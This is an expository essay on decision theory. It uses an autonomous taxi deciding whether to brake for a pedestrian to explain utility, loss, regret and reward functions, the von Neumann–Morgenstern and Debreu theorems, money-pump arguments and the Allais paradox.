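# Utility Functions from Axioms, and How a Loss or Utility Function Can Be Justified for an Agent's Task

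## Preferences, utility, loss and reward

A utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes that a person or group prefers. Economists use them to describe and advise people who choose under risk. Statisticians usually use a loss function instead, where lower numbers are better. Computer scientists who build agents by reinforcement learning use rewards, which are numbers that a program receives step by step and learns to accumulate. In each field, the function defines what counts as doing well, and the choice of estimate, model or behaviour follows from it.

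The older way to get a utility function was to propose one. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli suggested that the satisfaction money brings grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth, and that people should maximize average satisfaction instead of average money. As Buchak observes in *Decision Theory*, this assumes that everyone should maximize the same function. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead derived a utility function from one person's preferences between gambles. They laid down axioms for those preferences and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms ranks gambles as if by the average of some utility function.

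### A taxi and a pedestrian

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) mentions an autonomous taxi that carries passengers between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. A simpler version, without energy use, is enough to define the terms. The designer is the person or group whose preferences the taxi should serve. The agent is the taxi's control software, which makes the choices. A trip has three possible outcomes: the taxi arrives on time, arrives late, or crashes (hitting a pedestrian counts as a crash).

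On one trip the taxi approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb. If it brakes, it arrives late whatever the pedestrian does. If it drives on, it arrives on time provided the pedestrian stays put, but crashes if the pedestrian steps out.

A preference relation specifies, for any two options, which is at least as good as the other. The designer strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other. Here the designer strictly prefers an on-time outcome to a late one, and a late one to a crash.

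That ranking does not settle whether the taxi should brake, because the taxi has to choose between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. If the pedestrian steps out with probability p, driving on is the lottery that yields "crash" with probability p and "on time" with probability 1 − p. Braking yields "late" for certain.

A utility function u represents the ranking of outcomes if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. Many functions represent the same ranking, but they can lead to different decisions when outcomes are uncertain. For example, the values 2, 1 and 0 rank on time, late and crash correctly, and so do 1000, 999 and 0. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its utilities weighted by probability. With the first set of values, braking has expected utility 1 and driving on has 2(1 − p), so the taxi should brake only when p exceeds one half.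 With the second set, braking has 999 and driving on has 1000(1 − p), so the taxi should brake as soon as p exceeds one in a thousand.

Utilities that carry only an order are called ordinal, and averages of them are meaningless, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. To learn more than the order, one has to ask about lotteries, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Suppose the designer finds driving on with a one in a thousand chance of a crash exactly as good as arriving late for certain. (This figure is invented, and a real designer might insist on a far smaller one.) If "crash" is 0 and "on time" is 1000, then "late" must be 999. Only the zero and the unit of the scale can still be chosen freely. Subtracting 1000 from every value gives 0 for "on time", −1 for "late" and −1000 for "crash", and these numbers favour the same action at every probability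 of a crash. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant and adding any constant is called a positive affine transformation, and it never changes a ranking by expected utility.

All this presupposes that the designer judges lotteries by expected utility in the first place. The axioms are there to earn that assumption.

### Loss and regret

A loss function gives a number for how bad an action or prediction is, given what turns out to be true. Reversing the signs of the utilities 0, −1 and −1000 turns them into losses of 0, 1 and 1000. Regret is the gap between the result of an action and the best result available in the same state of the world.

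| | Pedestrian stays | Pedestrian steps out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | late: loss 1, regret 1 | late: loss 1, regret 0 |
| Drive on | on time: loss 0, regret 0 | crash: loss 1000, regret 999 |

Writers often treat loss and regret as the same thing. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026), for example, introduces a loss function and describes its output as "our regret" for deciding on one value when another is true. In the taxi example, this doesn't affect the decision. The expected regret of braking is 1 − p and that of driving on is 999p, so the two are equal at p = 1/1000, the same threshold as before. Converting a loss into a regret subtracts an amount that depends only on what the pedestrian does, so it changes the expected loss of both actions by the same amount.

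The agreement fails when the action influences the state. Suppose a pedestrian steps out half the time in front of a braking car, but only 0.08% of the time in front of one that keeps its speed. Driving on then has the lower expected loss, at 0.8 against 1 for braking, but braking has the lower expected regret, at 0.5 against about 0.8 for driving on. The better action therefore depends on which quantity the designer means to minimise.

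### Rewards over a whole trip

A real trip involves thousands of choices. The taxi repeatedly receives an observation (a camera image, a position) and acts (steers, brakes). The sequence of observations and actions up to any moment is the history. A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing an action after each history. The policy and the environment together produce a probability distribution over histories, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery whose outcomes are whole histories.

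A reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards. If the taxi receives −1 on arriving late, −1000 on crashing and 0 otherwise, the return of a trip equals its utility on the shifted scale. Many systems also discount rewards, so that a reward k steps later counts γ^k times as much, for some γ between 0 and 1. Discounting affects the agent's preferences. With one step per second and γ = 0.99, a crash a minute from now counts about 55% as much as a crash now.

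In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. They say that a single number per step may not be an adequate notion of a goal, but that it is surprisingly flexible. The stronger claim that rewards can capture every goal is called the reward hypothesis.

### Where the function comes from

In a statistical decision problem, someone must act on data from a source they only partly understand. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) included the loss among the things the statistician is given at the start, along with the possible decisions and the cost of making observations. He wrote that the loss "is to be regarded as a datum of the problem". Classical theory then developed around finding the best procedure for a fixed loss, although, as *Compatibility and Exclusivity of Loss Functions under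 Statistical Optimality* (2025) remarks, the loss is rarely fixed in practice.

In supervised learning, a program fits a rule to labelled examples, such as video clips of pedestrians marked with whether each one stepped out. *Learning functions, operators and dynamical systems with kernels* (2025) introduces the loss as "a given measurable function" and defines learning as minimizing its expected value. *Advances in Machine Learning* (2025) says that the choice of loss usually balances the problem at hand against the computational constraints of minimizing the loss. A simple loss for yes-or-no predictions is zero-one loss, which is 1 for any error and 0 for a correct answer. For the taxi, these losses equal the regrets under utilities of 2, 1 and 0. An engineer who trained a predictor this way and let the taxi brake on its answers would have set the threshold at one half without asking the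 designer.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in reinforcement learning the environment supplies the states, actions and transitions, but people have to design the reward, often with only descriptive guidelines. Research on reward design can start with an objective already given. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a teacher who replaces an original reward, typically a sparse one, with a more informative one so that the agent learns faster. In *MLREF* (2026), the task is to find the reward whose resulting policy scores highest on a fitness function that is part of the problem's definition. Choosing that fitness function raises the same question of justification as choosing a reward.

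In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) wrote that, except in special cases, we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. He offered AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, as a solution to both problems. AIXI deals with the unknown environment by averaging over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Hutter's proposal for the utility function is much less developed. The agent's input includes a reward, and he defines utility as the sum of future rewards. His reason is that humans will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

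As Hutter points out, the agent doesn't need to know the utility function beforehand, because it can learn from the rewards as they arrive. But someone still has to give out those rewards, so the designer still needs to know what to reward. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, uses the example of +1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, where the rules of the game largely determine what to reward. The same article gives driving a car as an example of a problem that is a challenge even to define, which suggests that the taxi's rewards would be hard to specify too.

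### What a justification has to answer

Asking whether an objective is justified means asking at least three questions, and a good answer to one may not help answer the next.

There may be no function that represents the designer's preferences. The designer may refuse to name a probability of a crash that would make driving on exactly as good as being late, because they do not accept that lives can be traded against minutes at all. Or the designer may prefer the fast route to the quiet one, the quiet one to the cheap one, and the cheap one to the fast one. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the fast route's utility would have to be greater than itself. Bowling and colleagues raise the worry about trade-offs for their own taxi, where a single number would have to combine safety, timeliness and energy use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories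 of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that resist comparison as one of four challenges to expected utility, along with infinite value, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

Preferences that can be represented by a utility function only partly determine that function. In the taxi example, ranking the three outcomes did not determine the braking threshold, but one answer about a lottery did. Even with that answer, the numbers have no absolute meaning, so a utility of 999 for "late" does not measure 999 units of anything. Two people's utilities also have no common unit. A designer who wants to add the passenger's utility to the pedestrian's therefore needs some further basis for converting between them, which neither person's preferences can supply.

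Buchak distinguishes whether preferences are consistent from whether they are reasonable. Someone who would accept nearly an even chance of hitting a pedestrian to avoid being late can have consistent preferences, represented by utilities of 2 for arriving on time, 1 for arriving late and 0 for hitting the pedestrian. Hardly anyone would want a taxi to use that utility function. A defence of a utility function for this task has to cover whose preferences count (the operator's, the passenger's, the pedestrian's) and whether three outcomes are enough to describe a trip. It also has to deal with consequences that are hard to quantify. Berger (1985) gives prestige and customer goodwill as examples of things that matter to a business but have no obvious scale of measurement, and a taxi company would presumably lose a good deal of both after a crash.

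### Justifying a function and explaining behaviour

Stefánsson writes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility theory to "explain, predict, and prescribe" choices. Only prescription bears on what a designer should build. Suppose an observer logs thousands of approaches to kerbs and finds that the taxi brakes whenever p is above one half. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 explain that record well and will probably predict what the taxi does on its next approach. But they give the designer, who wanted a threshold of one in a thousand, no reason to accept the taxi. Conversely, the designer may have excellent grounds for choosing utilities of 1000, 999 and 0, and training may still produce a taxi that brakes at some other threshold.

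Bowling and colleagues formally distinguish the maximizing agent from the holder of the preferences. In one version, the agent fills both roles. In the other, a designer holds the preferences and may observe things that the agent does not, such as a passenger's complaint the next day.

The word "preference" makes it easy to confuse the designer's preferences with the agent's. On one reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as popular among economists, preferences are choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgment that one option is better, and that explains the choice. A self-driving taxi at the kerb either brakes or drives on, so on the first reading it has a preference in every case it meets, including cases on which its designer never formed a view.

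## When preferences can be written as a utility function

### Rankings without chance

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes preferences as answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options, the taxi's designer is asked which is better or whether the two are equally good. The answers must meet two conditions. Completeness means that the designer answers every question, so for any x and y, either x is at least as good as y (written x ≽ y), or y ≽ x, or both. Transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. We write x ≻ y for strict preference and x ~ y for indifference.

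Preferences that match a utility function are complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. If there are only finitely many options, the converse also holds: any complete and transitive preferences match some utility function. To prove this, let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≻ y, the count for x also includes x itself, which the count for y leaves out, so u(x) > u(y). Completeness guarantees that these cases cover every pair. In the taxi example, u is 1 for a crash, 2 for late and 3 for on time.

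A designer can break either condition even when they rank the options consistently on each criterion. Suppose a designer is comparing a fast route, a quiet route and a cheap route. From best to worst, the order is fast, quiet, cheap on speed; quiet, cheap, fast on noise; and cheap, fast, quiet on price. A designer who prefers whichever of two routes is better on at least two criteria will prefer fast to quiet, quiet to cheap and cheap to fast, which is the cycle described earlier. A designer who ranks one route above another only when all three criteria agree avoids the cycle, but cannot rank any of these routes against each other.

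Cycles also turn up in real questionnaires. Osborne and Rubinstein asked people to compare nine holiday packages two at a time, which takes 36 questions. Only 15% of about 1,300 responses were fully transitive. A quarter of the participants violated transitivity among three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same weekend with its features listed in a different order. People who notice such a cycle tend to be embarrassed and change their answers, so a designer may well need to revise their first set of answers before any utility function can fit it.

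Sometimes the designer supplies choices instead of comparisons, picking one or more acceptable options from each menu. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice*, when there are finitely many options, these choices come from a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if the designer picks x from a menu that also contains y, and picks y from another menu that also contains x, then x must also be among the acceptable picks from the second menu. For example, a designer violates the axiom by picking the fast route over the quiet one, but picking only the quiet one when a third route is added.

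### Infinitely many options

Counting how many options each one beats can fail when there are infinitely many options. In an exercise, Osborne and Rubinstein describe someone who ranks every even positive integer above every odd one and otherwise prefers larger numbers. The numbers 2 and 4 each beat infinitely many odd numbers, so their counts are both infinite even though 4 is better. No utility function with whole-number values can represent this ranking, because the odd numbers would need ever larger values that all stay below the value assigned to 2. A function with fractional values can represent it, for example by assigning 1 − 1/n to each odd number n and 2 − 1/n to each even number n.

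The same trick works for any options that can be put in a numbered list. The first option on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and u(x) is the total weight of the options that x is at least as good as. The counting proof still works with weights in place of counts.

Some sets, such as the points on a line segment, are too large to list. Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each trip: the taxi's clearance from pedestrians and its punctuality. The designer always prefers more clearance, however slight the difference, and considers punctuality only when the clearances are equal. So (0.3, 0.1) ≻ (0.2, 0.9) ≻ (0.2, 0.8). This is called a lexicographic ordering, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. It is complete and transitive, but no real-valued utility function represents it. Osborne and Rubinstein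 credit this result to the economist Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954.

The proof supposes that some function u represents the ordering and derives a contradiction. For every clearance a, the trip (a, 1) is better than (a, 0), so u(a, 1) is greater than u(a, 0), and the gap between them contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers). If a > b, the trip (a, 0) is better than (b, 1), so the gap for a lies entirely above the gap for b. Picking one rational number from each gap would therefore give every clearance between 0 and 1 a different rational number. But Georg Cantor showed that the rational numbers can be put in a list and the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot, so there are too few rational numbers for this and u cannot exist.

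The argument depends on clearance varying continuously. If the taxi records clearance in whole centimetres and punctuality in whole seconds, up to some maximum, there are finitely many possible trips and a utility function exists. Osborne and Rubinstein give a similar example of a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats, where a customer wants above all to sit far back and breaks ties by sitting further to the left. The function 50 × row − column + 1 gives the seats the values 1 to 2,000 in the right order, because moving back one row always counts for more than any move along a row. The lexicographic problem can still arise for a taxi's software, even though a computer stores only finitely many values, once the designer has to rank lotteries, because probabilities vary continuously even when there are only three outcomes.

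### Debreu's theorem

Under the lexicographic ordering, a preference can reverse in the limit. For every whole number m from 2 upwards, the trip (0.5 + 1/m, 0) is better than (0.5, 1) because it has more clearance. But as m grows, that trip approaches (0.5, 0), which is worse than (0.5, 1). Continuity rules out such reversals. A preference relation is continuous if, whenever x₁, x₂, … approach x, y₁, y₂, … approach y, and each xₘ is at least as good as yₘ, then x is at least as good as y.

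*Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) gives a form of Debreu's theorem for complete and transitive preferences over options that are lists of d real numbers. A continuous utility function represents such preferences if and only if they are continuous.

A simple case shows why continuity helps. Suppose again that clearance and punctuality describe each trip, but that the designer's preferences are continuous and that more of both is always better. Consider the trips (t, t) as t goes from 0 to 1. The designer finds any trip x at least as good as (0, 0) and no better than (1, 1). Under continuous preferences, a path from a better option to a worse one must include an option exactly as good as any option ranked between them (MIT OpenCourseWare notes), so for some t the designer is indifferent between x and (t, t). There is only one such t, because the trips on the path keep getting better. Setting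 u(x) = t gives a utility function, since better trips match higher values of t.

Continuity is sufficient for a utility function but not necessary. A designer who cares only whether the clearance exceeds a metre has discontinuous preferences, since clearances just above a metre are as good as two metres but a clearance of exactly a metre is worse. A function equal to 1 above a metre and 0 otherwise still represents these preferences. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) shows that a complete ranking has a utility function exactly when it has a countable density property, meaning that there is a countable list of options such that, whenever x ≻ y, some option z on the list satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. The lexicographic ordering lacks this property because the list would need a separate entry for each clearance, to separate the punctual trip from the late one, and there are uncountably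 many clearances.

### How far a ranking fixes the numbers

If u represents a ranking, so does any increasing transformation of u, meaning any function of u that gives larger outputs for larger inputs. For example, u, 3u − 7 and u³ all put the options in the same order. Conversely, any function w that represents the same ranking is an increasing transformation of u, because options with equal values of u have equal values of w, and options with higher values of u have higher values of w.

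Even the relative sizes of the steps between values are arbitrary. If on time, late and crash have values 3, 2 and 1, the step from late to crash is as large as the step from on time to late. Cubing the values gives 27, 8 and 1, which keeps the same ranking, but the step from late to crash is now 7 and the step from on time to late is 19.

### Four axioms for lotteries

The taxi has only three outcomes, but there are infinitely many lotteries over them. If the designer's preferences between lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous in Debreu's sense, his theorem gives a continuous function U that ranks the lotteries. But U could be any continuous function of the probabilities. The designer's preferences need one more property for U(P) to be an expected utility.

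The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the probabilities as given. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* remarks that this is plausible for casino games and few other situations, and Leonard Savage later proved a theorem that derives the probabilities from preferences as well. The setup also assumes that the designer cares only about the final probability of each outcome, so that a lottery whose prizes are tickets to other lotteries counts as the single lottery it amounts to. Write aP + (1 − a)R for the lottery that leads to P with probability a and to R otherwise. The axioms are:

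- Completeness: for any lotteries P and Q, P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P.
- Transitivity: if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R.
- Continuity: if P ≻ Q ≻ R, there is a probability a, strictly between 0 and 1, such that Q ~ aP + (1 − a)R.
- Independence: for any P, Q and R, and any a greater than 0 and at most 1, aP + (1 − a)R ≽ aQ + (1 − a)R exactly when P ≽ Q.

Continuity implies that some chance of a crash is small enough to be worth taking. If the designer ranks arriving on time above arriving late, and arriving late above crashing, then some mixture of arriving on time and crashing must be exactly as good as arriving late. Textbooks state the axiom in several ways. One version in the MIT notes replaces this single mixture with two mixtures of the best and worst outcomes, one better than the middle outcome and one worse.

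To illustrate independence, suppose a dispatcher tosses a coin before each trip. On tails the taxi goes to the garage, and on heads it drives one of two routes, which the designer has to choose in advance. The taxi goes to the garage on tails whichever route the designer picks, so the garage shouldn't affect the choice. A designer who prefers the first route to the second should therefore also prefer "first route on heads, garage on tails" to "second route on heads, garage on tails". The axiom also requires the converse, and it requires both directions for indifference as well as for strict preference. The proof uses these equivalences repeatedly.

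A pessimistic designer who judges every lottery by its worst possible outcome breaks both of these axioms, as Osborne and Rubinstein show. The designer prefers on time to late, but any chance of a crash makes a mixture of on time and crash worse than late. No such mixture is exactly as good as late, which violates continuity. Independence requires the designer to prefer a 60% chance of on time and a 40% chance of late to late for certain. The designer is indifferent between them because both have the same worst outcome, late.

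Philosophers and economists dispute whether a rational person has to satisfy the four axioms. The theorem holds for any designer who does.

### The proof for finitely many outcomes

Completeness and transitivity imply that a finite set of outcomes has a best member B and a worst member W. If the designer is indifferent between B and W, independence implies that all lotteries are equally good, so a constant utility function represents the preferences. If instead B ≻ W, we can measure utility by comparison with the lotteries L(t), which give B with probability t and W with probability 1 − t.

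For the ruler to work, a higher chance of B must always be better. Take two probabilities s > t. L(s) is a mixture of B and W, and replacing its B with W leaves W for certain. Since B ≻ W, independence gives L(s) ≻ W. L(t) is the same as getting L(s) with probability t/s and W otherwise, because B then has probability t overall. Replacing that W with L(s) leaves L(s) for certain. Since L(s) ≻ W, independence gives L(s) ≻ L(t).

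The next step is to assign each outcome z a number v(z) from 0 to 1. If z is strictly between B and W, then by continuity there is a probability v(z) that makes the designer indifferent between z for certain and the lottery L(v(z)). There is only one such probability, because a higher chance of B would make the lottery better than z and a lower one would make it worse. Outcomes as good as B get v = 1, and outcomes as bad as W get v = 0. Decision analysts call the question of which probability makes someone indifferent a standard gamble. The taxi's designer answered one by treating a one in a thousand chance of a crash as exactly as good as being late.

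Now take any lottery P, which gives outcomes z₁, …, zₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. The designer is indifferent between z₁ and L(v(z₁)), so by independence replacing z₁ with L(v(z₁)) leaves the lottery exactly as good as it was. Do the same with z₂, and continue until no original outcome is left. By transitivity, the final lottery is as good as P. But only B and W can now occur, and the probability of B is

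U(P) = p₁v(z₁) + p₂v(z₂) + … + pₙv(zₙ).

So the designer is indifferent between P and L(U(P)). The designer always prefers a higher chance of B, so P ≽ Q exactly when U(P) ≥ U(Q). Since U(P) is the expected value of v, this is the theorem's claim. U is also linear, because the formula gives U(aP + (1 − a)Q) = aU(P) + (1 − a)U(Q).

Suppose someone else proposes another function w whose expected values rank the lotteries in the same way. Since z is as good as L(v(z)), w must give them the same value:

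w(z) = v(z)w(B) + (1 − v(z))w(W) = [w(B) − w(W)]v(z) + w(W).

The bracket is positive because B is better than W, and it is the same for every outcome. So w is a positive affine transformation of v. Conversely, any such transformation multiplies every expected value by the same positive number and adds the same constant, which keeps the ranking.

Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* divides the theorem into existence, uniqueness and a converse. The converse is that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because the ordering of numbers has both properties. Independence holds because the term (1 − a)U(R) appears on both sides and cancels. For continuity, a mix of P and R has the same expected utility as Q when the probability of P is (U(Q) − U(R)) / (U(P) − U(R)). A designer who uses expected utility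 therefore accepts all four axioms. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote the existence and uniqueness proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step.

### What the theorem adds to a ranking

The theorem allows far fewer transformations than a ranking of outcomes does. The MIT notes give the square root as an example. Taking square roots of utilities never changes the order of the outcomes, but it does change the order of the lotteries. Suppose on time is 1, a crash is 0 and late is 0.99999. The designer then accepts up to a one in 100,000 chance of a crash to avoid being late. The square root of 0.99999 is about 0.999995, and a designer with that utility for "late" accepts only one in 200,000. (Taking the square root after averaging would be harmless, because it is an increasing transformation of U. The trouble comes from doing it before.)

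Ratios of utility differences are the same on every permitted scale. The gap between on time and late is 1/100,000 of the gap between on time and a crash, whichever zero and unit the designer picks. This ratio is just the designer's answer to the standard gamble, so it describes their willingness to take a particular risk.

Independence also imposes a constant rate of exchange between lateness and danger. The MIT notes prove that if we plot each lottery as a point, with its probability of lateness on one axis and its probability of a crash on the other, the sets of equally good lotteries are parallel straight lines. In the taxi's case, a designer who assigns "late" a utility of 0.99999 would accept an extra one in a million chance of a crash to cut the chance of lateness by ten percentage points. The designer would accept the same exchange whether the trip was almost perfectly safe or already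 had a 10% chance of a crash.

### When a crash is infinitely bad

A designer might refuse the standard gamble and insist that arriving on time is not worth any chance of a crash, however small. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) formalizes this attitude as an axiom called Safety First, under which any lottery with a positive chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery without one. The paper shows that this axiom contradicts continuity. The designer prefers the gamble to arriving late if the chance of a crash is zero, but prefers arriving late if the chance is positive, so there is no probability at which the designer is indifferent between the two.

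Preferences like these can still be represented with numbers. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences satisfy the other three axioms but not continuity, they can be represented by expected utility with lists of numbers in place of single numbers, compared lexicographically. For the taxi, the first number could be 0 for a crash and 1 otherwise, and the second could be 1 for on time and 0 otherwise. The designer compares the expected first numbers, and looks at the expected second numbers only if the first are equal. This means choosing the lottery with the lower probability of a crash, and using punctuality only to break exact ties.

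No single real-valued function can replace the pair. The probabilities of a crash and of lateness can each vary continuously, so Debreu's argument about gaps and rational numbers applies again, with three outcomes instead of infinitely many. An engineer can come close if the taxi only compares lotteries whose crash probabilities are equal or differ by at least one in a billion. Assigning a utility of 1 to arriving on time, 0 to a crash, and any value strictly between 1 − 10⁻⁹ and 1 to arriving late then makes the crash probability decisive whenever it differs. If the difference were smaller, the taxi could still accept a higher crash risk to reduce its chance of being late.

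### Fast or slow

Suppose the designer does answer the standard gamble, and this time says that arriving late is exactly as good as a 99.999% chance of arriving on time with a crash otherwise. Then on time is 1, late is 0.99999 and a crash is 0. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The taxi can drive to the airport fast or slowly:

| | On time | Late | Crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
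| Fast | 0.95 | 0.049998 | 0.000002 |
| Slow | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

Both expected utilities are so close to 1 that it is easier to compare their shortfalls from 1. A late arrival reduces utility by 0.00001 and a crash reduces it by 1. The expected shortfall for fast driving is 0.049998 × 0.00001 + 0.000002, or about 2.5 in a million. For slow driving it is 0.20 × 0.00001, or 2.0 in a million, so slow driving is better.

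A positive affine transformation makes the same comparison easier to read. Subtracting 1 from every utility and multiplying by 100,000 gives 0 for on time, −1 for late and −100,000 for a crash, so the unit is one late arrival. Fast driving has an expected utility of about −0.25 and slow driving has −0.20. Fast driving's crash risk is as bad as 0.2 late arrivals per trip, and its better timekeeping prevents only 0.15.

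Suppose instead that the designer had answered 0.99998, accepting a crash risk of one in 50,000 to avoid being late. The loss from a late arrival doubles to 0.00002, while the loss from a crash stays at 1. The expected loss is then about 3.0 millionths for fast driving and 4.0 millionths for slow driving, so fast driving is better.

Fast driving becomes the better option when the accepted risk rises above about one in 75,000. At that point, its 15 percentage point reduction in the chance of being late offsets its 2 in a million chance of a crash. The decision is just as sensitive to the estimated crash risk. With the original answer of 0.99999, fast driving would also be better if its chance of a crash fell from 2 in a million to below about 1.5 in a million.

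A designer who accepts a risk of one in 100,000 in the standard gamble and a designer who accepts one in 50,000 can both satisfy the theorem's four axioms. Each then has a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, but the first designer should build a taxi that drives slowly and the second a taxi that drives fast. A designer who can say only that the acceptable risk lies between those two figures hasn't settled how the taxi should drive.

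## Whether a rational agent must obey the axioms

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to a designer whose preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. A designer whose stated preferences violate one of these axioms can revise the preferences or reject the axiom. Most arguments for revising them describe a series of trades in which someone who violates the axiom pays for something they could have had for free. Philosophers usually take these arguments to show that a rational person must obey the axiom, but some writers on AI take them to show that a sufficiently capable machine will obey it. The claim about machines is a prediction, so it needs different support.

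### Transitivity

The usual defence of transitivity is the money-pump argument. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a new professor in 1955 who can have a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor gives up prestige only for a large raise, so he prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. He starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and his preferences would lead him to make the same trades again.

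A professor who knew which trades he would be offered could stop early. He would foresee that if he accepted the second trade, he would then pay to get from B back to A and end up with A less $60. He would rather keep C, having paid only $20. So he would make only the first trade, and get a contract he prefers to the one he started with.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) answered this in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* with a pump that works on people who look ahead. Suppose the dean announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the meeting. The first is to pay $20 and keep A. The second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C, both for free. If the professor refuses all three, he keeps A and pays nothing. He prefers C to A, so he would accept the third offer. At the second he is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B.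 So at the first he is choosing between A less $20 and B, and if $20 is small enough he pays. He would accept at every stage, and accepting ends the meeting, so the argument doesn't depend on him still trusting his own judgement after making a mistake. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers can push the payment past a million dollars.

Some cyclic preferences look sensible. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, a traveller prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. We can remove the cycle by treating staying at home with cowardice and staying at home without it as different outcomes. But if we may split outcomes freely, we can remove every cycle this way, and transitivity rules out nothing. Gustafsson's rule is to treat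 two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. That seems right to me, but it makes transitivity depend on a judgement about which differences it is rational to care about.

The professor's preferences are strict all the way round, and as Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out, the classic pump covers only cases like his. Someone who cares only about taste may be unable to tell one lump of sugar in coffee from two, or two from three, and still prefer three to one. Those preferences are intransitive, but there is no strict cycle to exploit. Gustafsson creates one by offering three gambles on the same chance event:

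| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First gamble | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Second gamble | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Third gamble | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

The first gamble is better than the second in event 1 and just as good in the other two. If being better in one event and never worse makes a gamble better, the drinker prefers the first gamble to the second. By the same reasoning, they prefer the second to the third and the third to the first, so the money pump works again. This dominance principle is plausible, but it is closely related to independence, which needs its own defence.

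Gustafsson says that his argument doesn't try to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. He thinks it irrelevant how likely anyone is to meet the dean, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. A designer does care about likelihood, but a cycle can be wasteful even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, repeats Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers being in Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time on taxi rides. An autonomous taxi with those preferences about where to wait for passengers would waste time driving between the cities without anyone exploiting it. I think this is a better reason than the chance of meeting the dean for keeping strict cycles out of a machine.

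### Independence

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people answer in a way that breaks independence. In the usual modern version, someone draws one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls, and the prizes are as follows:

| | Balls 1–89 | Balls 90–99 | Ball 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
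| 2A | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B, because they don't want to risk a certain million, and also prefer 2B to 2A, because they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize.

No utility function fits both answers. With the utility of nothing set at 0, preferring 1A to 1B means that u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.89u($1m), which simplifies to 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m). Preferring 2B to 2A means that 0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m). These two inequalities contradict each other, however much or little the person likes risk.

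The table also shows that the popular answers violate independence. Within each pair, balls 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option the person picks, so under independence they can't affect the choice. On the other eleven balls, 1A matches 2A and 1B matches 2B. Leonard Savage gave the popular answers at first, then changed his mind after laying the choices out by ticket number. A taxi designer might make the same pair of choices by accepting more lateness to eliminate a one-in-a-million chance of a crash than to reduce a 10% chance by the same amount.

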